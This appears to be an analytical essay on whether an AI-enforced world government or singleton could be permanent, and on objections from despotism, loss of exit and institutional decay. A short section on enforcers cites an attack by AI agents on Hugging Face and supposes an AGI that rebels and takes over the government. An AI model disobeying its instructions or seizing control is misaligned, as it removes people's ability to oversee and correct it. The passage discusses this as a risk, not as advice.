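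Distance would make disputes harder to contain. A radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A distant colony could complete a revolution long before the central government heard of it. If star systems are easy to defend, the government could not reverse the revolution by force. The defensive advantage that might prevent a divided civilisation from uniting could therefore also help to break up a united one.

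A singleton might send AGI enforcers with the first settlers. These copies of the same AI would then have to interpret its rules identically for millions of years, with very little chance to consult each other. If colonies were so far apart that nothing one did could affect another, each could have its own singleton under Bostrom's definition, without any having defeated the others.

To be permanent, a singleton would have to overcome all of these dangers. If it faced five separate threats, each with a 1% chance per century of breaking it up, it would last about 2,000 years on average. Removing four of them would extend that to only 10,000 years.

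Someone who is unsure whether a singleton can be permanent should still take the possibility seriously. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new singleton has no risk of collapse and a 50% chance that it has a 5% risk per century. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is then slightly above 50%. If it lasts that long, the probability that it is permanent rises above 99%.

### Whether the enforcers would obey

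AI enforcers would have to follow their instructions even when no human could check on them. Developers can't yet build systems that reliably do this, as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed. An enforcer of a permanent constitution would have to follow its instructions for millions of years, perhaps while clever people tried to persuade it to break them.

Today's failures are not strong evidence about what people could eventually build. An established singleton might have centuries to improve its enforcers. But a government that seized power during an intelligence explosion would have to start with the systems available at the time. It might have to hand its army to machines it did not fully understand, or rely on human soldiers who could turn against it.

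The world could also stay under a single decision-maker even if its AI enforcers were unreliable. An AGI that rebelled might take over the whole government, pursue different goals, and be even harder to remove than the people it replaced. Reliable AI therefore matters more for preserving a particular constitution than for preserving rule by a single decision-maker.

### Would an unequal empire break up?

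Wendt expects an empire that denies its subjects equal recognition to break up eventually. Fear or habit may keep them quiet for centuries, but he thinks they still want recognition.

Wendt's claim is convincing about past empires, but it depends on features of people and armies that advanced AI might change. A ruler who could design his subjects might leave out the desire for recognition. Even with ordinary human subjects, machines that never needed pay or persuasion would make repression much easier. A dictator who grew bored with forced respect might grant his subjects equality, as Wendt would expect, but he could also create a few companions whose respect he valued and leave everyone else unequal.

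A world state whose members recognised each other as equals should be more durable. It could also prevent secession, which a system of independent states has no right to do. But Wendt doesn't think force alone would hold it together, and he considers whether despotism, nationalism or the lack of an outsider might destroy it from within. He thinks despotism is unlikely in a state built on equal recognition, though he admits each citizen would have very little voice in one so large.

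Wendt responds to the problem of nationalism by arguing that nations seek independence because others have refused to recognise them. A world state could recognise them and leave culture, the economy and local politics in their hands. They would then have joined by consent and would have less reason to leave. This explanation fits former colonies better than it fits Slovakia. Czechs and Slovaks were equal citizens of a democracy when their leaders agreed to dissolve Czechoslovakia at the end of 1992. Wendt could reply that both new countries hoped to join a wider European union, as they later did, while a nation leaving a world state would have no wider union to join. That might make leaving less attractive, but it would not stop people from wanting to govern themselves.

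A world state would have no foreigners, which is a problem for Wendt because he believes that people and states know who they are through others who recognise them. He answers that a world state's citizens and member nations could recognise it, and it could recognise them, as already happens within countries. It could also define itself against the age of wars that came before it, much as Germany today defines itself partly against the Nazi state.

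Memories of war might well hold people together for several generations. But Germany also has neighbours, and a few Germans still remember Nazi rule. Fear of anarchy would be unlikely to last ten thousand years unless some of the people who had lived through it were still alive.

### Lasting without steering

*The Choice Transition*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, gives an argument for permanence that does not depend on a single ruler. It describes history as a succession of blind forces. Physical processes produced life without aiming at it, and biological evolution produced human culture in the same way. Neither could look ahead, so neither could prevent what came next from becoming the main influence on events. People or AIs who steer deliberately can look ahead, and if they became good enough at steering, they could anticipate new forces and allow only those they approved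 of. Deliberate steering might then remain dominant forever unless something like an alien invasion interrupted it.

Some sufficiently powerful agent or group would have to understand how new forces arise, care about the distant future and be able to act on a shared plan. The essay suggests that even a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate could do this, because its people could agree to stop a threat they foresaw while still making most decisions for themselves. A single ruler would find it easier to act consistently, but would still need to understand and control the forces that emerged within its own government.

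A singleton might also last a long time without steering anything. Bostrom's definition requires it to be able to control the major features of its domain, but not to care what happens in a thousand years. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a singleton that doesn't care would be more likely to let its power slip away gradually.

A government that keeps its power might still change its values. In the early thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. According to Forethought, the crusade killed about 200,000 people. The papacy still exists, but in 1965 the Catholic Church declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. An AGI-enforced constitution would be an attempt to prevent such changes.

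Values can also outlast the institutions that first adopted them, and Forethought considers the survival of values much more important than that of any particular regime. It suggests that the American founders' liberal values might last an extremely long time if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built them into its AGI. Those values have already changed a great deal. Several founders owned slaves, so an AGI that enforced their values exactly as they held them would produce a very different country from today's.

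A government with lasting power and fixed values could still fail to bring about the future it wanted. Assadi says that a world government would make it possible for humanity to choose its future but would not guarantee it, because choosing also requires knowing a lot about long-run consequences. *The Choice Transition* gives the example of factory farming, which arose from markets and many people's wish to eat meat, and which many people find repugnant. A world government could let something similar develop for centuries without intending it. Powerful AI might make this more likely if the government let AI-run businesses compete freely, since these could pursue growth without the scruples that sometimes restrain human owners and employees.

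It would also matter when a singleton formed. Assadi notes that competition can change what decision-makers value before anyone has the power to stop it. A singleton that formed after a thousand years of rivalry among digital minds might be very good at pursuing goals that almost nobody alive today would have chosen.

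## Objections from despotism, loss of exit and lack of consent

The best-known objection to a universal state is that it would destroy freedom and then collapse. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant wrote that despotism brings peace only on "the graveyard of freedom", by weakening everyone's powers. He preferred peace through a balance between vigorously competing peoples. Because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, he expected a single power ruling all nations to become a "soulless despotism" and end in anarchy.

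Rawls says he is following Kant, but he turns Kant's sequence into two alternatives. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife".

A government can become despotic when nobody can resist it, but it collapses when too few people obey it. If a despotic world government collapsed within a few decades, the main danger would be the wars that followed. If something prevented its collapse, the despotism might never end.

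Technology has made collapse less likely. In Kant's time, a ship took weeks to carry an order across the Atlantic, but Wendt points out that governments can now project force anywhere on Earth. The danger of despotism hasn't faded in the same way. Reinhold Niebuhr, a twentieth-century theologian who wrote on international politics, argued that a world government whose subjects felt little loyalty to each other would need authoritarian methods to make them obey, regardless of distance.

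Kant feared a universal monarch with arbitrary power, but his ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens. His objection from despotism is therefore much weaker against a world government that starts with a good constitution and keeps it.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains how a global despotism might last. Totalitarian governments try to remake human nature, imposing an official ideology and using police terror and control of the economy to make people conform. Authoritarian governments are less ambitious, and Caplan notes that they have often lasted a long time. The main totalitarian governments did not, and he asks whether their short duration was inevitable or lucky.

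Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and only military defeat ended it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors softened both regimes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect made farming private again. By 1985 the Soviet party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who soon lost control of his moderate reforms.

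Caplan thinks communist regimes changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the system had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

They were unwilling largely because they could see that life was richer and happier in other countries. Senior officials travelled abroad more than most people. A totalitarian regime can shield its future leaders from foreign ideas by cutting off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then falls behind its neighbours and may become easy to conquer.

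A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate without fear of invasion. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century's regimes. But each additional independent country is a place where liberal reforms might begin.

Caplan has few cases to work with, and he admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case. Under a world government, officials who had never seen a free country could still read about past ones, unless the regime destroyed the records or taught people not to believe them.

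Caplan thinks technology could solve the problem of succession in totalitarian regimes. Better surveillance would help less than most people assume, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics within the party. Brain scans might expose them, genetic tests might keep people with independent temperaments out of office, and drugs might make everyone more docile. Scientists might also learn to stop ageing, so the leader would never need a successor. Caplan believes Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition.

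### What Caplan's 5% means

Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. He accepts that this involves guesswork, and says how his estimate would change under various conditions.

| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
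| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

A global tyranny that lasted 900 years would not count, so the chance of any global tyranny must be higher than 5%. The figures also imply that Caplan sees at most a 20% chance that the number of countries will fall to one, because 25% of 20% is already 5%. Someone who thought unification had a 50% chance, but otherwise agreed with him, would put the risk at 12.5% or more.

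The law professor Ilya Somin recommends Caplan's chapter but does not discuss the 5% figure. In *Perils of World Government* (2008), he guesses that if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%". That is compatible with Caplan's 25%, though the two estimates address different questions. Somin still thinks even a small risk of such a terrible outcome should make people hesitate.

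In a later essay for the Cato Institute, he adds that small risks accumulate. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The chance that it would become one within a century is 63%, not the 37% he gives, which is the chance that it would remain a democracy. The correct figure makes his argument stronger. He also thinks the annual risk could exceed 1%, since much of the world's population is poor and has little experience of democracy.

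Caplan reports two replies from Bostrom. The first is that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answers that any world government will begin democratically, and that the danger is what it becomes later. The second is that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan doubts that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Recent AI developers have held only short leads, which supports him so far, though an intelligence explosion might change that. If conquest is a real possibility, a democratic union formed beforehand looks more attractive than Caplan allows.

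In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could help bring about the greater threat of totalitarianism. In his chapter, he concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, but would bring a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism that people would otherwise avoid. The trade is worth accepting only if totalitarianism is less than 60% as bad as extinction. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

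### Soldiers and officials who would not refuse

Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Communist hard-liners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose a ruler needs ten army units to crush a protest, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 65%, and its example may encourage others. If the ruler uses machines that run the same AI model, they are likely to all obey or all refuse. AI could also replace the clerks, tax inspectors and judges who can now delay an order, leak it or resign. Caplan's totalitarians worried that secret sceptics would rise through the party, but sceptics could not do so if the party no longer needed human officials.

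People could build machines that refuse unlawful orders. A police robot that applied a constitution might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But this safeguard would depend on whoever could change the machines' instructions, perhaps a dozen people, rather than on the many soldiers in an army.

The same danger exists within a single country. But a national dictator with a robot army still has to reckon with other countries' robot armies, and the ruler of a world government would not.

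### Nowhere else to go

Somin opposes world government for the same reason he favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders. In his essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that people often have more power when they "vote with their feet" than when they vote in elections. One ballot almost never decides who governs, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy. A family choosing between two countries decides which government it will live under, so it has good reason to learn about both.

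Migration also puts pressure on governments, because a state that taxes too heavily or treats people badly may lose workers and investment. Nobody could move away from a world government that did the same. Somin wrote in 2008 that people would have no recourse except violent rebellion, at least if they could not vote the government out.

People are less free to leave their countries now than this argument implies. Fewer than one person in twenty lives outside their country of birth, partly because other countries refuse to admit would-be migrants. A world government could open those borders, and people could then choose among many provinces with different laws. Somin acknowledges this but replies that many governments restrict movement even within their own territory. Communist states, for example, made it hard for peasants to move to cities.

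Internal migration would put pressure on provincial governments only over the issues they controlled. It would put no pressure on the central government, and for some AI rules that would be deliberate. If a company could escape a ban on building superintelligence by moving to another country, the ban would not protect anyone. So some of the loss of exit is necessary for the safety that a world government is supposed to provide.

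AI might also weaken foot voting even without a world government. States now compete for productive workers because they need labour and tax revenue. A government that got most of its income from AI and robots could let people leave, or even encourage them to. Those who left would still benefit, but the government would no longer worry about losing them.

### One voice among eight billion

In 1994 the political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Wendt cites, described a dilemma about the size of democracies. Citizens of a small state can take a real part in its decisions, but many of the problems that matter most to them are beyond its control. A larger state can deal with more of those problems but gives each citizen less influence.

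Denmark's parliament has 179 members for about six million people. A member who spent one minute listening to each person they represented would need about 23 days without a break. In a world parliament of 700 members, this would take about 22 years.

People in small countries would lose the most voice under a world government. An Icelander's share of the vote would shrink about 20,000-fold, and an Indian's about sixfold. Wendt replies that large democracies already have this problem and are not unstable because of it. Representatives, modern communications and local decision-making all help. He adds that people may accept a government because it protects their equality and makes them better off, even if they have little say in it.

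Wendt's reply shows that a large democracy can survive, but Somin worries about whether voters could control it. He asks how well Americans would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese people, and vice versa. AI advisers might help voters if the government did not control the advisers.

### The cost of different wishes

Even a perfectly responsive world government could not give everyone what they wanted. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore treat country size as a trade-off in *The Size of Nations* (2003). A larger population can share the cost of things like defence, courts and embassies, but its members are likely to disagree more about what the government should do.

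Suppose people's political preferences are spread evenly along a line 100 units long, and each government adopts the policy in the middle of its section of the line. Each unit between a person's preference and the policy is as bad for that person as losing $100 a year. A single world government would cost each person $100 a year to run. Five governments of equal size would cost each person $500 a year, because a fifth as many people would share the cost of each one.

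| Number of governments | Running cost per person | Average cost of unwelcome policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $2,500 | $2,600 |
| 2 | $200 | $1,250 | $1,450 |
| 5 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $250 | $1,250 |

Five governments do best here. The averages also hide large differences between people. Under a single government, people in the middle of the line lose nothing from unwelcome policy, while people at either end, who might belong to small religious communities, lose $5,000. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions need a degree of separation that a global state could not allow.

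Now suppose that the five governments race to build AI, and that the danger costs each person the equivalent of $2,000 a year. The total for five governments rises to $3,000, so a single government that prevented the race would be better. But people could keep the five governments and add a world authority for AI alone. If it cost $100 per person to run and disagreement over its rules cost another $300, the total would be $1,400.

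Somin writes for the Cato Institute that a world government would be pointless unless it overrode some of the world's diversity. This is true, but a global rule against releasing engineered diseases would override much less of it than a single family law for the whole world. This difference is the best argument for a federal division of powers, and it answers much of the objection from diversity.

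The harder problem is keeping the authority narrow. Somin observes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a world authority and a national government disagree about which of them should decide a question, one of them must be able to settle the disagreement and enforce its answer. Pogge would divide ultimate authority between them by subject, but someone would still have to decide which subject a dispute fell under. An authority over AI could reasonably claim jurisdiction over chip factories, power stations and university laboratories.

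But a government can grow without becoming a tyranny, and Canada and Australia are still free countries. Their history is a reason to expect a world government to do more than its founders intended, but it is weaker evidence that it would become despotic.

### Whose world government?

Postcolonial critics worry more about who would create a world government than about what it might become. In 1901 H. G. Wells imagined an Anglo-American-led "New Republic" that would grow into a world state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected racial theories but still gave this state a civilising mission.

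B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar of international law, argues that a world state is already taking shape. He means the network of international institutions that powerful countries have set up or adapted, such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. He says this emerging state has "an imperial character" because the institutions serve transnational business and rich states at the expense of poorer countries, and weaken those countries' power to make their own economic decisions.

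This network has no monopoly of force, but Chimni's argument may also apply to a world government that grew out of existing institutions. The UN Security Council's permanent members are still the five powers that received their seats in 1945, apart from changes in who represents China and Russia. No African country is among them, and any of the five can veto an amendment to the Charter. An AI authority founded by today's leading developers might preserve their position in the same way.

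Glen Coulthard, an Indigenous political theorist in Canada, raises a problem for Wendt in particular. He argues that people who accept recognition on a colonial state's terms may become more firmly tied to its view of who they are. A world state could give everyone equal legal standing and still require some peoples, who had no say in what recognition meant, to give up their own forms of land ownership or government.

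One answer is that inequality is already severe, and rejecting a world government would not end it. Most of these critics agree, and do not want a return to isolated sovereign states. Chimni wants labour and social movements to make both national and international institutions more democratic. Adom Getachew, a political theorist, sees stronger postcolonial states, regional federations and a redistributive economic order as ways to resist domination. A world government founded on fair terms might serve some of the same aims, but the countries with the most influence over those terms would lose the most if they were fair.

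### Force without accountability

Wendt's strongest reply is that critics compare world government with an ideal, when sovereign states already use violence against outsiders without answering to them. In 2003 he asked to whom the United States was accountable for the thousands of civilians it had killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He thinks any lack of accountability in a world state would be far smaller.

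AI strengthens his point. A Kenyan has no vote on how much risk an American or Chinese laboratory may take, though an accident there could kill her. Even a one-in-eight-billion share of the decision would be an improvement, especially if she could also go to court.

But people under anarchy have some protection that does not depend on votes, since they can flee to another country or their government can find allies against the one that threatens them. These protections often fail, as they did for many of the civilians Wendt mentions. If a world state stopped answering to its citizens, everyone would be in the position of those outsiders, and no other country could shelter or defend them.

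### If the government never ended

Permanence makes recovery from mistakes much more important. Suppose a democracy has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and a dictatorship has a 4% chance of becoming a democracy again each year. In the long run, the government would be a dictatorship 20% of the time. If the yearly chance of recovery were only 0.1%, it would be a dictatorship 91% of the time. If recovery were impossible, the government would eventually become a dictatorship and remain one. Caplan and Somin both give reasons why recovery would be harder without other countries, and obedient machines could make it harder still.

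This problem seriously weakens the federal reply. If the central government had a 1% chance each century of permanently removing the limits on its power, those limits would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A division of powers that serves a country well for two centuries is therefore not enough. The provinces would need a lasting way to resist the central government, such as control over some of the military and police forces.

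Bostrom's idea of a singleton that enforces only a few background rules is less vulnerable to these objections, if nobody can add to its powers. It would also answer much of the objection from diversity. But if nobody could change it, its mistakes would be permanent. A ban on all AI above some level of ability might prevent a disaster this century and then, for thousands of years, deny people cures that such AI could have found. The case for making a rule permanent is strongest when the rule would do little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary.

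Wendt's reply about accountability is somewhat weaker because the powers that now act without accountability eventually decline, but a permanent world state would not. The reply still holds if the alternative is also permanent. People who expect anarchy to end in extinction, or in conquest by whoever wins the AI race, could reasonably accept a world state with serious faults.

None of these replies fully answers the objection from consent. Even if everyone alive agreed to a world government, their descendants would not have agreed to it. Countries also bind people born after their founding, but those people can emigrate, amend the constitution, secede or rebel. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, so that each generation could choose for itself. A world government could let each generation vote on whether to keep it,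 but the choice would be real only if its enforcers obeyed a vote to dissolve it, in which case the government would not be permanent.

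## Objections from lost competition and institutional decay

A world government that nobody could dissolve would also have no neighbours, and neighbours do a lot to limit the damage from bad governments. Bostrom lists the lack of neighbours as one disadvantage of a singleton. If one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others might overtake it, invade it or intervene in some other way. Some of its people might emigrate. Foreign inventions might reach those who stay, and flourishing countries might give them a model for reform or revolution.

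When a government fails its people, other countries can overthrow it, take in those who leave, or give its leaders an example to learn from. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had caused well over a million deaths. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, shortly before he began opening China's economy. Under a world government, a failing province could still get most of this help, but a failing central government could not.

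| What other states can do | For a failing province | For a failing world government |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake it | Other provinces can | Nobody can |
| Invade or intervene | The central government can | Only rebels can |
| Take in its emigrants | Other provinces can | Nobody can |
| Supply new technology | Other provinces can | Nobody outside can |
| Serve as a model | Other provinces can | Only past societies can |

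These corrections are slow and unreliable even now. North Koreans have had a far richer country on their border for half a century, and their government has not changed course. Unification also does not in itself make failure more likely. If every government has a 10% chance of going badly wrong, on average 10% of people will live under a bad one, whether the world has one government or a hundred. But if there is only one, its failure would harm everyone at once.

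### Decay without rivals

The economist Robin Hanson describes a slower danger in *Will World Government Rot?* Some systems, such as biospheres and industries with many firms, keep accumulating improvements. Others become rigid and eventually die, and his clearest example of these is large software systems. Programmers add features and adapt the code to new machines haphazardly, so once separate parts come to depend on each other. Each change then makes the next one more expensive. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but the owners almost always eventually discard it and start again.

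Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems, empires and older firms, which grow more slowly than young ones. Industries innovate much less when very few firms dominate them, and he blames strict regulation for the rising cost of nuclear power. He doesn't claim to know whether global governance is more like an open industry or an ageing organism, and he asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

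Hanson's examples vary in strength. By his own account, old firms are no more likely to die than young ones. The studies he cites on concentrated industries test for an "inverted U", in which innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition, so they do not support unlimited rivalry either. He later added a 2023 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries but then levelled off.

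Most of those states had rivals, so competition did not prevent their decay. Hanson similarly writes in *our eight great contests* that the empires of the farming era often fell because their key norms decayed from within. But competition did supply successors. A decayed world government might have none, so it might last a long time in poor condition. A speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online dialogue, expects an organisation without rivals to degrade until it is barely competent enough to survive, and then to collapse when two crises happen at the same time.

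A large institution that went centuries without serious rivals and kept reforming itself would be evidence against Hanson. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a partial test. From the 1630s the shoguns tightly restricted contact with foreigners, and they faced no serious outside threat for about two centuries. Their government struggled to repair its finances and fell within fifteen years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. But commerce and literacy grew during their rule, so a society can evidently progress while its government decays.

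Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy. Advanced AI might also weaken the cause of decay Hanson describes. If machines could easily rewrite a legal code or a large program from scratch, tangled rules would not have to accumulate for centuries. People would still have to agree on the new rules, and those who benefited from the old ones would resist.

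### One fatal choice for everyone

Even a well-functioning world government could make one fatal choice. Hanson compares civilisation to a person whose mood changes every month and who will die in any month when it turns suicidal. To live to 83, this person must go about a thousand months without a suicidal mood. A civilisation that is to last trillions of years would have to survive far more changes of mood, and under a single government the worst one would affect everyone. Hanson points to historical mass suicides, most of them by communities that had lost a battle and preferred death to capture.

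If a world government's risk of collective suicide were 13 in 100,000 per year, close to the American suicide rate, it would have about a 99% chance of surviving a century but only a 27% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

The comparison with one person's moods probably exaggerates the danger. A government consists of many people, and a suicidal mood would have to spread through most of them and last through several elections. People under a world government would also have no conqueror to fear, which removes the usual motive for mass suicide.

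People seem more likely to destroy themselves through a shared mistake than through a shared wish to die. In 1856 and 1857, many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because they believed a prophecy that this would bring back the dead and drive out the British. Tens of thousands starved. A minority refused to take part, but a world government with enough power might not let anyone refuse.

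Whether division helps depends on how far the damage from one government's choice can spread. Suppose each government has a 1% chance per century of making a fatal choice. If the choice kills only its own people, ten independent countries would almost never all die in the same century. But if any one of them can kill everyone, the risk that everyone dies is nearly 10% with ten countries and 1% with a single government. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten everyone wherever it began, so for this danger Hanson's argument supports having fewer decision-makers. It supports having more when the harm would stay local, for example if one country banned a medical technology that its people later needed.

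### A capable government with the wrong goal

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that decay and collective suicide are far from immediate concerns, because present forms of government can't manage a whole world. A world government built on one of them probably wouldn't last long. He worries more that a better form of government might succeed.

In an interview for The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Robin Hanson calls futarchy, a system he invented, a substantially better way to make collective choices. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals. Traders in prediction markets then bet on the results of proposed policies, and the markets determine which policies to adopt. A government that worked this way might be competent enough to run the world, and the future would then depend greatly on its goals. Hanson gives the example of a government that aims to preserve itself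 for as long as possible and to please its residents in the meantime. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals from appearing while its population shrank comfortably toward extinction.

The shrinking would come from what Hanson calls cultural drift, in which customs and values change in harmful ways that nothing weeds out. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* outlines a 2024 talk in which he argued that competition between cultures matters more for adaptation than change within a culture. According to *Our Big Oops*, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant elite culture worldwide. Health, wealth and peace also mean that cultures rarely die.

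If Hanson is right, much of the loss of competition is happening without a world government. He says that national policies on medicine, finance, aviation and much else have converged because officials belong to an international community and don't like to stray far from its consensus. Keeping 193 independent states would preserve few real policy experiments if their officials all copied each other.

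In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that past governments left room for competition partly because they were too weak to replace it. More competent governments would widen the range of outcomes. Places with harmful goals would decline faster, while those with good goals might reverse their decline. He expects this variety to be useful in the long run, after a painful transition. But that requires many places, so that people can copy the successful ones or move to them. A world government would have one set of goals, and if they proved harmful, there would be nowhere else to copy or move to.

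Hanson's argument would be weaker if competence tended to improve a government's goals. Voters who saw an accurate forecast of their own extinction, for example, might choose different goals. No country has adopted futarchy, so its competence is also speculative, although capable AI advisers could raise the same problem. An incompetent world government would not be safe either, because if its main task were to stop people from building dangerous AI, incompetence could be as deadly as bad intentions.

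### Divided Europe and imperial China

The best-known historical evidence for the value of rivalry comes from comparing Europe with China. Two thousand years ago, Rome and the Han dynasty ruled rather similar empires, with tax-funded professional officials and standing armies. Both empires fell. The Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century, but nobody rebuilt Rome's empire in western Europe. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Scheidel argues that this failure was good for Europe, because competition between and within states encouraged the political, economic and scientific breakthroughs that created the modern world.

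China's Ming dynasty sent great fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century, at enormous cost and for little material benefit. The voyages stopped when preferences at court changed. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, quotes his description of the voyages as "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". Columbus, by contrast, could ask more than one court, and he found support in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

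European thinkers could also escape a ruler by moving abroad. John Locke fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683, when the English government suspected him of plotting against the king, and came home after the revolution of 1688. Koyama, citing the historian Joel Mokyr, notes that Europe was politically divided but shared a common culture, so exiled scholars could still reach readers across the continent. In China, Qing officials persecuted intellectuals through "literary inquisitions".

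Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, explains why rivalry might improve governments. Rulers would like absolute power, elites would rather not contribute to the state, and commoners would rather not pay taxes or fight. The threat of conquest forces them to compromise. States that fail to compromise disappear, and the survivors copy each other's weapons, finance and science. Turchin's example of failure is Poland-Lithuania, which its neighbours divided up in the eighteenth century after it lost its capacity for internal cooperation. But a state can also be attacked for reforming. Poland adopted a reforming constitution in 1791, and Russia invaded the following year to overturn it.

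China's divided periods also support Scheidel. Confucianism, Taoism and Legalism all took shape before the first unification in 221 BC, while states were competing for survival. Turchin cites Kenneth Chase's finding that gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when China was divided and stalled under unified regimes. Comparing periods within China is in one way better than comparing China with Europe, because it holds much of the geography and culture constant. *Networks and the Resilience and Fall of Empires* (2018) warns against treating either region's path as inevitable, and notes that China was divided again in the tenth century and in the first half of the twentieth.

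The timing of Europe's growth is a problem for Scheidel's argument. Income per person in Britain was similar to China's before 1750, according to *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (Aoki 2021), even though western Europe had by then been divided for more than twelve centuries. Aoki builds on the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, who argues that Europe pulled ahead because it escaped a shortage of land, partly through its colonies. Scheidel answers that rivalry drove Europeans to seek colonies in the first place. Koyama adds that institutions may have diverged long before incomes did. Both replies are reasonable, but they show at most that political division was one necessary condition for growth.

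Scholars also disagree about which kind of division mattered. In *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, Heller suggests that rivalry between states could have made them as centralised and autocratic as China's Warring States. The division of power within each country prevented this in most of Europe. Koyama describes how landowners held much of the economic and military power while the Church held the ideological power. Turchin is not convinced that this internal division was important. The dispute matters for world government because such a government could tolerate independent churches, cities and courts, but not independent armies.

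### What so few cases can show

Koyama writes that nobody yet knows "how much it mattered" that Europe was divided, because history has no control group. Europe and China also differed in their access to coal and colonies, their marriage customs and their distance from the Eurasian steppe. Scheidel and Turchin think the threat from mounted nomads pushed China to unite, while western Europe was far enough away to stay divided. But that distance also protected western Europe from many invasions, which might have helped it prosper even under a single emperor.

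Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) points out that the regions influenced one another, which makes it harder to isolate the decisive factor. Europeans fought their wars with gunpowder, a Chinese invention.

By a rough calculation, the fact that western Europe industrialised first is real but modest evidence that only a politically divided region could have. Suppose that five regions could have industrialised first: western Europe, China, India, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Western Europe and Southeast Asia count as divided because they lacked recurring large empires. If division made no difference and each region was equally likely to be first, a divided region would be first 40% of the time. If only a divided region could be first, the figure would be 100%. Someone who gave these two hypotheses equal odds should therefore become about 71% confident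 in the second after learning that western Europe came first.

More cases would help, and Turchin adds classical Greece, medieval northern Italy and the Hanseatic League, all groups of competing states that innovated rapidly. But such examples are weak evidence unless we also count the places where rivalry produced nothing remarkable. For example, Southeast Asia did not industrialise first, and much of western Europe lagged behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after Rome fell. Turchin wants researchers to test such theories with large historical databases and explicit mathematical models.

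The evidence is also about economic growth and invention, not survival. If rivalry speeds up invention, it will speed up dangerous inventions too, including unsafe AI.

### The price of rivalry

Competition led European states to keep large armies. By Koyama's estimates, Prussia had 4% of its people in the army in 1750 and Sweden had 8.5% in 1707, compared with about 0.5% in Qing China. Wars were more frequent in Europe than in China, but the most devastating premodern wars happened in China. So unity reduced the number of wars without preventing the worst ones. Competition became more dangerous in the twentieth century, when rivalry between European states led to two world wars, and because of nuclear weapons, another could be far more destructive.

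Competition can also reward traits that nobody values, as it did when agriculture spread. For this reason, one speaker in *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a post of the same dialogue about rivalry, would ban settlements on other planets until a world government could manage them. Hanson has long worried that a world government might impose such a ban. Independent colonies could give a government of Earth some of the outside competition it would otherwise lack.

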